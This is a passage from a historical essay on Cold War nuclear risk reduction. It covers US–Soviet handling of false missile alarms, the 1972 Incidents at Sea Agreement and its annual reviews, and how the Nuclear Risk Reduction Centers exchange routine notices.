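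Washington apparently sent nothing. American newspapers reported the alarm on 11 November, and two days later Ambassador Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from Brezhnev. In the text that Vance (1979) forwarded to Carter, Brezhnev cites only "reports" as his source. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything on the day. Brezhnev accepted for the sake of argument that the cause was an error, but he called the event "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He said there should be no errors in such matters, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary.

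Brezhnev's message was close to a request for clarification, but he did not mention the 1971 agreement or use ATOM 555, and he sent the message through his ambassador four days after the event. The protocol's duty to answer therefore did not clearly apply.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's concern was sincere. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and pointed out that the Soviet news agency, TASS, had published the same argument. NATO was to decide in December whether to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and a scandal about American computers would have helped the missiles' opponents. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the concern was reasonable. In a memo posted by the National Security Archive, he noted that such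 alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and asked whether Washington would not be worried by a similar Soviet one. Both men may have been right, since Brezhnev could have been worried by the alert and still used it for propaganda.

The suspicion delayed the American reply to Moscow. On 14 November the Pentagon gave the Dutch defence attaché the gist of what had happened, because the Dutch defence ministry expected a question in parliament the next day. On 28 November the State Department told its diplomats to brief all the NATO allies on the test data and the six minutes. Moscow got its reply only on 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, from an official well below the secretary of state. According to the National Security Archive, the reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy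 answered that this was not satisfactory, and that a "profound and natural concern" had prompted the original message.

The allies' version contained its own mistake. The State Department had attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no such alert. As with Johnson's message about the Liberty, the officials writing the explanation did not have all the facts, even though this time they had nearly three weeks.

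In March 1980 a Soviet training exercise set off an American alarm. The Soviet navy launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, and the computed range of possible targets for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). Article 4 required advance notice only if the planned flight went beyond Soviet territory towards the United States, so it didn't cover a missile aimed somewhere else, even if the missile looked threatening for the first few minutes. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) acknowledges this kind of gap, noting that the earlier agreements covered "some, but not all" launches of strategic missiles.

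At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD could see no missiles, and the numbers on different screens neither matched nor fit a sensible pattern of attack, so the officers soon concluded that the data were false. The threat assessment conference had meanwhile triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours.

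The same thing happened on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater blamed a failed chip in the equipment that sent messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly transmitted test messages that listed zero attacking missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, so this explanation was not certain.

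As in November, the sensors had detected nothing, so Article 3 did not plainly apply. But Article 5 seems more relevant than before. Between the first alarm and the second, the Americans had an unexplained fault that could send bomber crews to their aircraft, and they were trying to reproduce it. If they had told Moscow on 3 June, Soviet officers would have known how to interpret the same activity on 6 June. Journalists saw the danger at the time and asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert, raise their own and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

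There is no record of a notification. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, brought up the alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them on 16 June. Muskie assured him that false signals could not create a danger of war, because people would always judge them first. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion and found that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war.

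This was the official answer to the question of threshold. It reasonably describes what American officers would have done, but it leaves out the Soviet officers. A risk of war can also arise because the other side sees engines starting and does not know why, and Muskie could not vouch for the Soviet officers' judgement.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

By the usual account, a little after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring station outside Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken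 sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

Article 3 fits this case better than the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because the signal came from a sensor and not from a test program or a faulty chip. Nobody at the station knew that the sensor had picked up sunlight, so on a plain reading the Soviet Union had detected unidentified objects, even though sunlight is arguably not an "object". War could also plausibly have started by mistake that month. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years.

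The message ATOM 222 would have asked the Americans whether they had launched anything. No such message has come to light, and the United States seems to have learned of the alarm only after the Cold War, when Petrov's former commander wrote about it. The story rests largely on the two men's recollections, and the records that would show whether anyone in Moscow thought of the agreement are not public. Moscow may have stayed silent because Petrov had only minutes to decide, and by the time the leadership could have drafted or approved a message, it would have been reporting a flaw in its warning system to the country that system was watching.

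The surviving evidence cannot rule out that one of the governments used the codes. In 1977 the Department of Defense noted that former presidents had released no details of their hotline messages apart from those of 1967. Papers on the alarms have also emerged slowly. A US government panel declassified one of the Pentagon's progress reports, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), only in January 2025. Still, Brezhnev's complaint and Dobrynin's questions would be odd if Washington had already notified Moscow about the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

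### Groups and reactors outside the original text

The 1971 agreement was written mainly with the two governments' own weapons in mind. The duty to render a weapon harmless falls on "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved", which is no help if a terrorist group has stolen or built one. In June 1985 the two sides signed a common understanding about the agreement. By later accounts, it committed them to use the hotline if they learned of a nuclear incident caused by an unauthorized group.

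The announcement gave few details. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*, an American arms control official said that this understanding and another signed with it "break no new ground". That is plausible, because a government could already have reported a terrorist bomb as an "unexplained incident". But stating this explicitly meant that neither side would have to wonder, in the first hour after an explosion, whether the agreement applied to a weapon that belonged to neither of them.

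The agreement did not cover civilian accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours or the United States. On the morning of 28 April workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination, and Sweden asked the Soviet government for an explanation. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

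This silence about Chernobyl did not breach the 1971 agreement. There was no weapon, so Article 2 did not apply, and no missile warning system was involved. Article 5 refers to "unexplained nuclear incidents" in general, but its purpose is to avert nuclear war, and nobody was likely to mistake a burning power station for an attack. Chernobyl contaminated a large part of Europe, but it created little risk of war, which was the agreement's threshold.

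After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued guidelines on exchanging information, but they were not binding. Five months after Chernobyl, its member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on emergency assistance. The IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017) still treats the two as the main legal instruments in the field.

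The convention instead requires a state to notify others when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiation safety. The duty covers reactors run by companies under the state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own. The notice must include the "assumed or established cause", so a state can report before it is sure of the cause. States may report nuclear weapons accidents but don't have to.

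### The loss of K-219

The next serious Soviet accident involved both reactors and weapons. On 3 October 1986, a week after the convention opened for signature, an explosion tore open a missile tube on the submarine K-219, roughly a thousand kilometres north-east of Bermuda. Seawater had leaked into the tube and reacted with the missile's liquid fuel. The submarine surfaced with a fire on board, and sailors died in the explosion and in the effort to shut down the reactors. It sank with its nuclear warheads on 6 October, in water more than five kilometres deep.

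This time, according to contemporary press accounts, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, informed President Reagan in writing on 4 October and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. The Soviet news agency reported it the same day.

The 1971 agreement probably did not require this message. If Gorbachev's assurance was correct, the accident did not involve a possible nuclear detonation, so Article 2 did not apply. But the United States might have misread an explosion in a nuclear missile's tube close to its coast, and Article 5 allowed Moscow to explain such an event. It is uncertain whether Soviet officials had the agreement in mind. They had other reasons to be prompt, because the world had condemned their silence over Chernobyl and Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Reykjavik a week later.

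Despite the early message, some Soviet officers later blamed the accident on a collision with an American submarine, which the US Navy denied. The duty to make the weapons safe would also have had little practical effect, because the crew could not keep the submarine afloat, let alone disarm its missiles.

K-219 was also easier for the other side to see than the false alarms were. American aircraft and ships could watch the submarine burning on the surface, so Moscow could not have kept the accident secret for long. The false alarms appeared on screens inside guarded buildings, and the other side could see at most some aircraft taking off. In the public record, the only prompt notification concerned an accident that the United States was about to discover anyway, and there were no notifications under Article 3, which was written for events that only one side can see. Four or five cases are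 too few to establish a rule, though, and the archives may hold others.

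## Did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement make naval encounters safer?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for close encounters between US and Soviet warships. It probably made them safer, although the best-known figures for the improvement are based on little evidence, and both governments kept using warships to press political claims. Unlike a false missile alarm, a near-collision between warships is visible to both sides, and someone on each ship usually has a camera.

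### Collisions and close passes

Until about 1960, most of the dangerous encounters took place in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet frontier, and for a time across it, to take photographs and record signals. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one estimate that more than 200 American airmen died or disappeared in these incidents.

Cold War confrontations spread to the sea as the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that sailed worldwide. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that the historian David Winkler blames this build-up, the American war in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two fleets. Soviet ships followed American carriers to gather intelligence, and American ships and aircraft watched the Soviet fleet. Neither side could order the other away, because the high seas are open to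 everyone, so crews harassed each other instead. Pilots flew low over masts, gunners aimed at passing ships, and captains "shouldered" opposing ships, pushing up against them to make them turn. A carrier is easy to harass because it has to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land, so a destroyer can stop flight operations by cutting across its bow.

On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker was guarding the carrier Hornet in the Sea of Japan when a Soviet destroyer repeatedly came close. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, one observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two of them within 50 feet. The two ships eventually scraped together, and the next day Walker collided with a second Soviet destroyer, the Gordyi.

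Each government accused the other of causing the collision deliberately, or at least recklessly. Washington protested to the Soviet embassy. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that Walker had lowered its fenders before making contact, which he took as proof of intent. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) collects several theories held by American officials from newspapers of the time. The Soviet captain might have misjudged the distance while harassing the Americans on general orders. Moscow might have wanted to create an incident over Vietnam, or to retaliate for American aircraft buzzing ships bound for North Vietnam. Senator John Tower blamed either a "very stupid Soviet sea captain" or a deliberate provocation by Moscow.

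The US Navy also named the wrong ship. It called the first Soviet destroyer the Besslednyi, and American books repeated this for decades. In 2005 a retired Soviet captain, Anatoly Sobolev, wrote in a Vladivostok newspaper that he had commanded the destroyer, that it was the Veskii, and that Walker had run into him. He also claimed that a Soviet film of the collision had persuaded the Americans to drop their complaint, though his word is the only evidence for this. The two sides still disagreed about who had hit whom, even though the collision happened in clear weather, in front of two crews and at least one film camera.

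The ships could already send each other messages. After the second collision, the Soviet commander signalled to the Hornet by flashing light, accusing the American destroyers of dangerous manoeuvres and the Walker of "hooligans action". But the two navies lacked a shared set of short signals for announcing a manoeuvre before it caused an accident.

On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water on another attempt, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The bomber might have hit the carrier if its path had been slightly different. Moscow might also have suspected that the Americans had shot it down.

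### What the two navies agreed

The United States had proposed talks that spring, before the bomber crashed, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Relations between the two countries had improved by then, and *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) argues that the agreement was possible only because of this improvement. The Soviet navy also had its own reasons for wanting an agreement. In 1970 it held an exercise with more than 200 ships, far too many to keep clear of the Americans who came to watch. According to Redden and Saunders, a Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to operate close to American ships far from home.

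Naval staff negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Gorshkov, who had accused USS Walker of ramming his ships five years earlier, signed for the Soviet Union.

The provisions below come from summaries by Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists.

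| Working part | What each side must do |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Keep well clear of the other side's ships, stay out of the way of its formations, and take special care near ships that are launching or landing aircraft |
| Surveillance | Watch from a distance that avoids any risk of collision, without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship under observation |
| Simulated attacks | Never practise attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges |
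| Signals | Use recognised signals when ships are in sight of each other, and warn nearby ships of exercises with submerged submarines |
| Advance notice | Announce actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead |
| Information | Pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals |
| Annual review | Meet every year to discuss how well both sides have kept to the agreement |

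The agreement also commits captains to the international rules for preventing collisions. These rules determine which ship must give way. According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), they do not fully account for a ship whose job is to follow another. There were also no internationally recognised rules for military aircraft that met ships or each other.

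In 1974 the two navies adopted a special code to supplement the international signals. A captain first sends the group YV1 to show that the next groups come from this code. He can use flags, a flashing light or, in poor visibility or an emergency, the radio. The code has short phrases for what another captain most needs to know, such as that a ship is about to launch aircraft, or that it has received a message but not understood it. The coded hotline messages of 1976 use the same idea, but they needed approval from the top of the government, whereas a captain can hoist a flag on his own authority in less than a minute.

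Under the Navy's 2008 instruction, an American ship must promptly report any encounter that may have broken the rules, and the Navy may raise it with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. These exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", and officers must not describe them as such. The US government makes any protest through diplomats. The crew has fifteen working days to produce a full report for the annual review, with a chronology, a chart and a list of the signals each ship sent and acknowledged. The Navy considers clear video "by far the most convincing evidence", preferably with part of the filming ship in the foreground for perspective. It requires the same reports when the Russians accuse an American crew. The instruction dates from long after the Cold War, so practice in the 1970s may have been less orderly.

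The first annual review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, with Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel leading the American delegation (Winkler, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016). It led to a protocol, signed on 22 May, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The protocol protects merchant and fishing vessels but places few obligations on them. The two governments must tell the crews of these vessels about the rules, but a trawler captain does not have to learn the special signals.

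The agreement covers submarines only on the surface and sets no minimum distance in yards or metres. The encyclopedia entry says that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, presumably because it did not want to discuss where its own submarines went. The closest the agreement comes to a minimum distance is a requirement, quoted in Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), that a surveillance ship "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision". The 1972 text left fixed distances to a joint committee, which never agreed on any.

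A fixed minimum distance would have been easier to enforce using photographs. But it would have had to suit both a fishing patrol boat and an 80,000-ton carrier, in calm water and in a gale, and a large enough distance would have kept surveillance ships from seeing anything. Because the agreement instead tells ships to stay "well clear," two captains can honestly disagree about what that means, and the two navies have to deal with the results at their annual review.

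### How many incidents were there?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from an article that Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, published in 2009, some 35 years later. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one, and he misdates the Walker collisions by a year. The figures may well be right, but they can't be treated as a navy's official statistics.

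The yearly total depends heavily on how an incident is defined. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations against one American vessel, USS Harlan County, within eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. If all eight counted separately, one ship on one mission would have accounted for a fifth of the supposed yearly total of forty.

The best-known public inventory of naval accidents does not help establish whether the agreement made encounters safer. In 1989 William Arkin and Joshua Handler listed 1,276 accidents in the world's major navies between 1945 and 1988, as Streifer and Sabitov note. The list includes accidents of every kind, not only encounters between the American and Soviet navies, and it omits many hundreds of Soviet accidents that were kept secret.

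Even if incidents did fall from a hundred to forty, that would not show that the agreement caused the fall. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement existed, and a new rise in 1970. A comparison that starts from a year with many incidents will make almost any measure look effective. The fall could also have come from other changes around the same time. Relations improved, American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and new international collision rules came into force in 1977. No public count exists of how often the two fleets met, so it is impossible to say whether the average encounter became safer.

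The figures could also understate the improvement. Once captains knew that the navies would review their encounters every year, they had more reason to record minor ones that they would once have ignored.

The testimony of people who dealt with the Soviet navy is more convincing. John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy secretary, was expanding the American fleet to fight the Soviet one and had little reason to flatter it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in 1985 he said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes a more useful explanation he gave journalists in 1983. When one type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters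 joined up with their bombers, and the Americans had changed their procedures. This account is stronger evidence than the yearly totals because it describes specific changes that the agreement led both sides to make.

### The Mediterranean in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, sixteen months after the agreement was signed. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support their allies. Tensions led the United States to put its forces on alert on 24 October, but Pedrozo writes that the two navies had no serious incident, and he gives the agreement part of the credit.

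The agreement seems to have played some part in keeping the Soviet and American fleets from clashing in October 1973, though not too large a one. Captains who think a war may start within hours already have strong reasons to avoid a collision. By some accounts, Soviet ships also practised attacks on the American carriers in the last days of October, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's ban on simulated attacks. Nobody fired, and the ships stayed apart. The agreement may have mattered most by giving both fleets the same idea of normal behaviour, so that a ship could signal it was behaving normally by keeping its guns pointed fore and aft.

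### Annual reviews under strain

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the reviews in a different way. The following April, USS Harlan County was in the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises, and the alleged violations against it came just before a review in Moscow. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the meeting, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense did not approve. According to Winkler, the reasoning of M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, prevailed. Cifrino argued that if the Americans postponed, the Soviets could claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the right place to seek redress for violations.

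The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but refused the more lavish hospitality. Its hosts were offended, and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks stayed cordial, but for the next few years the hospitality was on what Winkler calls a "saltines and seltzer" basis. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia.

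A more serious interruption came in 1985. That March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission. By the usual account, the Pentagon then cut back the social programme for the Soviet delegation, the Soviet navy postponed its visit in response, and the review meeting took place months late. Neither side withdrew from the agreement, but the episode shows that politicians could interfere in a meeting that naval officers regarded as their own.

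### USS Kitty Hawk and the submarine

On the night of 21 March 1984, the Soviet nuclear-powered submarine K-314 rose into the path of the American carrier USS Kitty Hawk in the Sea of Japan, and the two collided. By later accounts, the submarine had been shadowing the carrier, lost track of it and came up to look for it. Nobody died, but the collision damaged both vessels, which were almost certainly carrying nuclear weapons.

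The agreement was of little help in this case. Its rules on keeping clear depend on each captain being able to see the other, and a submerged submarine has no duty to signal its position to the ship it is following. American officials treated the collision as bad seamanship rather than an attack. This was easier to conclude because no sensible commander would attack an aircraft carrier by putting his own submarine under its bow. If the submarine had damaged the carrier and left unseen, it would have been much harder for them to work out what had happened.

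### The Black Sea bumping of 1988

On 12 February 1988, Soviet warships warned off two American ships, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron, and then deliberately ran into both. The American ships had sailed into waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The American government wanted to assert the right of innocent passage, under which a ship may cross another country's territorial waters as long as it does nothing threatening. Soviet law allowed foreign warships this right only in certain lanes, none of which were in the Black Sea. Moscow had sent a diplomatic protest when the same two ships made a similar voyage in 1986. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) describes the Soviet frigate that struck Yorktown as trying to force it out of Soviet waters.

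The agreement dealt with the high seas, so it did not clearly apply to the dispute over innocent passage in the Black Sea. Better signals would not have helped, because the two sides already understood each other. The governments settled the matter as a legal dispute in September 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of innocent passage, and the United States said it had no further need to assert that right there.

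The naval agreement also became a model for a broader military agreement. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the most senior U.S. military officer, proposed a similar forum for confrontations over land and in territorial waters. The resulting Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in June 1989, covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, the dangerous use of lasers, and dangerous interference with command and control networks. According to the U.S. Navy's instruction, the negotiators worked directly from the 1972 text.

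### The agreement between the United States and Russia

Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations, and the reviews continued after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* mentions a meeting in Moscow on 8 June 2016, and the Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another there on 25 July 2018. Russia has similar agreements with eleven other NATO members, including Britain, France and Turkey, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*.

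Dangerous encounters have also continued. In 2016, after Russian aircraft had buzzed an American destroyer and a fighter had rolled over a reconnaissance plane, Winkler called such events "rare hiccups". In June 2019 a Russian destroyer came within 50 to 100 feet of the cruiser USS Chancellorsville while a helicopter was preparing to land on it. According to the American account in PBS's *U.S. and Russia blame each other in near collision of warships*, the cruiser had to put its engines into full reverse. Each side blamed the other, as in May 1967. In November 2020 Russia said that one of its destroyers had threatened to ram USS John S. McCain in a bay near Vladivostok that Russia claims, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia Says It Threatened to Ram U.S. Warship in Sea of Japan*. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black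 Sea and then struck its propeller. Russia denied any contact.

Three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Winkler acknowledged that the war could justify withdrawing from agreements like this one. He still wanted to keep it, because the negotiators had designed it for times when one captain's misstep could look like an act of war. It is unclear how regularly the two navies have met since the invasion.

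### Why did it last?

One explanation for the agreement is that both navies could get hurt. This fits the timing, because Moscow showed little interest while its ships mostly stayed near home, and accepted talks once its intelligence ships, bombers and large merchant fleet were within reach of American harassment. Redden and Saunders think the most important motive was probably both governments' fear that a collision could draw in nearby ships and grow into a wider war. Relations also improved at about the same time, so it is unclear from the signing alone which mattered more. The years after 1979 are more revealing, because the agreement survived when relations collapsed but the shared danger remained. Détente was evidently not needed to keep the agreement going, though it may have been needed to get it signed.

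Professional contact probably helped too. Winkler (2000) argues that Soviet and American officers could put ideology aside and speak frankly because they were all seamen. Soviet delegates disowned the invasion of Afghanistan in 1980, which seems to support this argument, but the evidence comes largely from participants who were proud of their role. Lehman's examples show that the officers could also change what their ships did, because they commanded the fleets. Without that authority, frank talk would have achieved little.

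The agreement provided only limited privacy. The US Navy does not normally classify the details of an incident, and Lehman discussed the 1983 review at a news conference. But officers could complain without making a public accusation. In 1967, newspapers reported the Walker collisions within a day, senators demanded action, and Gorshkov responded in print. Neither navy could then easily admit a mistake. Under the agreement, an attaché who receives a complaint with a chart and a video can pass it on without embarrassing his government.

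The agreement depended on conduct that each side could observe. Bahney and colleagues argue that rules about visible objects were easier to put into practice, and the contrast with submarines supports this. But visibility was not enough, since the Walker collisions had plenty of witnesses and the two sides still disagreed. After 1972, the navies could compare the same film with a rule they had both accepted, in a meeting where each would want something from the other. Equal danger and visible conduct explain the agreement's results better than friendship between sailors does, because without them the officers would have had little to trade and no way to check whether the other side had kept its word.

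Sceptics can fairly say that the agreement removed only accidents and bad habits. Governments kept using ships to challenge each other when they thought a claim was worth the risk, as in the Black Sea in 1988 and near Vladivostok in 2020. Redden and Saunders find the same thing in encounters between American and Chinese vessels, which a looser maritime agreement has covered since 1998. They find that the rules are adequate, but that one side sometimes wants the encounter to be dangerous. A signal book will not stop a captain who has orders to bump another ship, but his action is easier to recognise as deliberate when most other captains follow the book.

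## What do the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do, and when have they mattered?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are two offices, one in the State Department in Washington and one in the Defence Ministry in Moscow, whose staff exchange official notices day and night. Almost all of these notices are routine, giving, for example, the date of a missile test or the new location of a missile. The public record contains one clear case, from September 2001, in which the United States used the centres to explain a military move that Russia might have misread.

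### A smaller job than the senators wanted

The idea for the centres came from a working group on nuclear risk led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the group's 1983 interim report called for centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Their staff would exchange information about actions the other side could misinterpret, stay in contact if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and discuss each side's nuclear doctrines and forces. In the original plan, American and Soviet specialists would have worked together in each capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not* (1987).

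The Senate backed the idea in 1984, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study it. The much narrower agreement that followed on 15 September 1987 set up a communications link and a list of notices to send over it. The centres were not "intended to have a crisis management role", according to the official commentary in the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

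Officials in both capitals had wanted less than the senators did. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon was "downright hostile" because it feared that Soviet staff would use the centres for spying. American negotiators said that Kremlin officials had the same worry about a centre in Moscow. The State Department was unenthusiastic at first, and the agencies argued for months over which of them would host the American centre. The Pentagon also had a strong influence on the talks, since Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, co-led the American delegation (Reagan Library, 1987). Some American commentators later suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the proposal to limit Congress's influence over arms negotiations.

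Gottemoeller and Zhukov put more of the responsibility on Moscow. They write that the Americans proposed various roles for the centres, including giving notice of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping them strictly nuclear. One of the two intelligence reports they cite, the CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986), supports a milder version. At the first meeting, in May 1986, the Soviet delegates preferred to listen to the American proposals. They tried to link the subject to arms control and got the Americans to add the word "nuclear" to the centres' name. That sounds more like caution than insistence, though the Soviet side may have become firmer over the next year of talks.

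Some American supporters of the idea also favoured a modest start. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) proposed separate national staffs and thought the centres should begin as clearing houses for information. In a crisis, experts might use them to exchange technical details, for example about a damaged reactor, but the two men thought it unwise to use them to settle disputes. They also accepted that Moscow might use the centres to spread disinformation. Both had belonged to the senators' working group, so the 1987 agreement was closer to the views of some of the group's members than the 1983 report suggests.

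The two governments dropped the idea of mixed crews but agreed to admit liaison officers from each other's embassies. That access was one reason the Pentagon did not want the American centre in its own building, and the State Department took it on in late November 1987.

### What the governments agreed to send

The first protocol to the agreement that created the centers lists only two kinds of notice: notices of planned missile launches under the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, and those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It doesn't list the urgent notices in the 1971 agreement, which were still meant to go over the hotline.

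The governments may add to the list whenever they make a new agreement. Either may also send any other message "as a display of good will". All messages stay confidential unless both governments decide otherwise. The agreement has no end date, but either government can leave with twelve months' notice.

The first addition came within three months, when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and required each side to tell the other when it moved or destroyed these missiles and when its inspectors would arrive. The centres did not open until 1 April 1988, two months before the treaty took effect. Their directors met in Washington that month to settle the wording of the messages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the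 two sides agreed on more than three dozen standard messages for this treaty alone. The American centre had 17 staff, with Russian speakers on every shift. The Soviet centre, under Major General Vladimir Medvedev, also organised the inspections themselves.

The agreement on launch notices followed on 31 May 1988. It requires 24 hours' warning of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, regardless of the missile's direction. Had it been in force in March 1980, the Soviet navy would have had to announce the four missiles that set off an American alarm that month.

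Each launch notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The treaty text, reprinted in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), lets the sender keep some details secret. For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, and it can make the impact area as large as it likes. A notice stays valid for four days, so the sender doesn't need to issue a new one if bad weather causes a short delay. The sender also doesn't have to report a cancellation, so the other side's radar crews may wait four days for a launch that has been cancelled.

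### How a notice travels

If Russia plans to test an intercontinental missile, the 1988 agreement requires it to notify the United States at least a day before the launch. Officers at the Moscow centre fill in the standard message and send it to Washington in Russian. A communications officer there passes it to a watch officer, who translates it and prepares a cable for the agencies that need it. These include the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, whose staff telephoned Colonel Odom in the middle of the night in 1979. If a radar then detects a missile rising from Russia, the officers on duty should already know that a test is due.

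The responsible agency drafts each American notice. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, watch officers check the draft's format and treaty compliance before other staff review it. The centre then sends the notice in English within the treaty's time limit, and the Russians translate it.

The standard formats save time on approval as well as translation. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized" because the governments have already agreed on what each one contains. A senior official doesn't need to approve each notice, as one must with hotline messages. But a standard form can only describe an event its drafters foresaw.

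Staff at the two centres also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end, so they should notice a broken link quickly. The first link used two satellite circuits, fax machines and floppy disks that held the encryption data. By 2023, the lines ran by satellite and undersea cable, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). The American centre had a handful of officers on the State Department's fifth floor and two backup sites.

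### How much traffic is there?

In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union, about five a day. The United States and Russia later exchanged over 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The centre's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov annual figures for the treaty's last years of normal operation.

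| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices from the United States |
|---|---|---|
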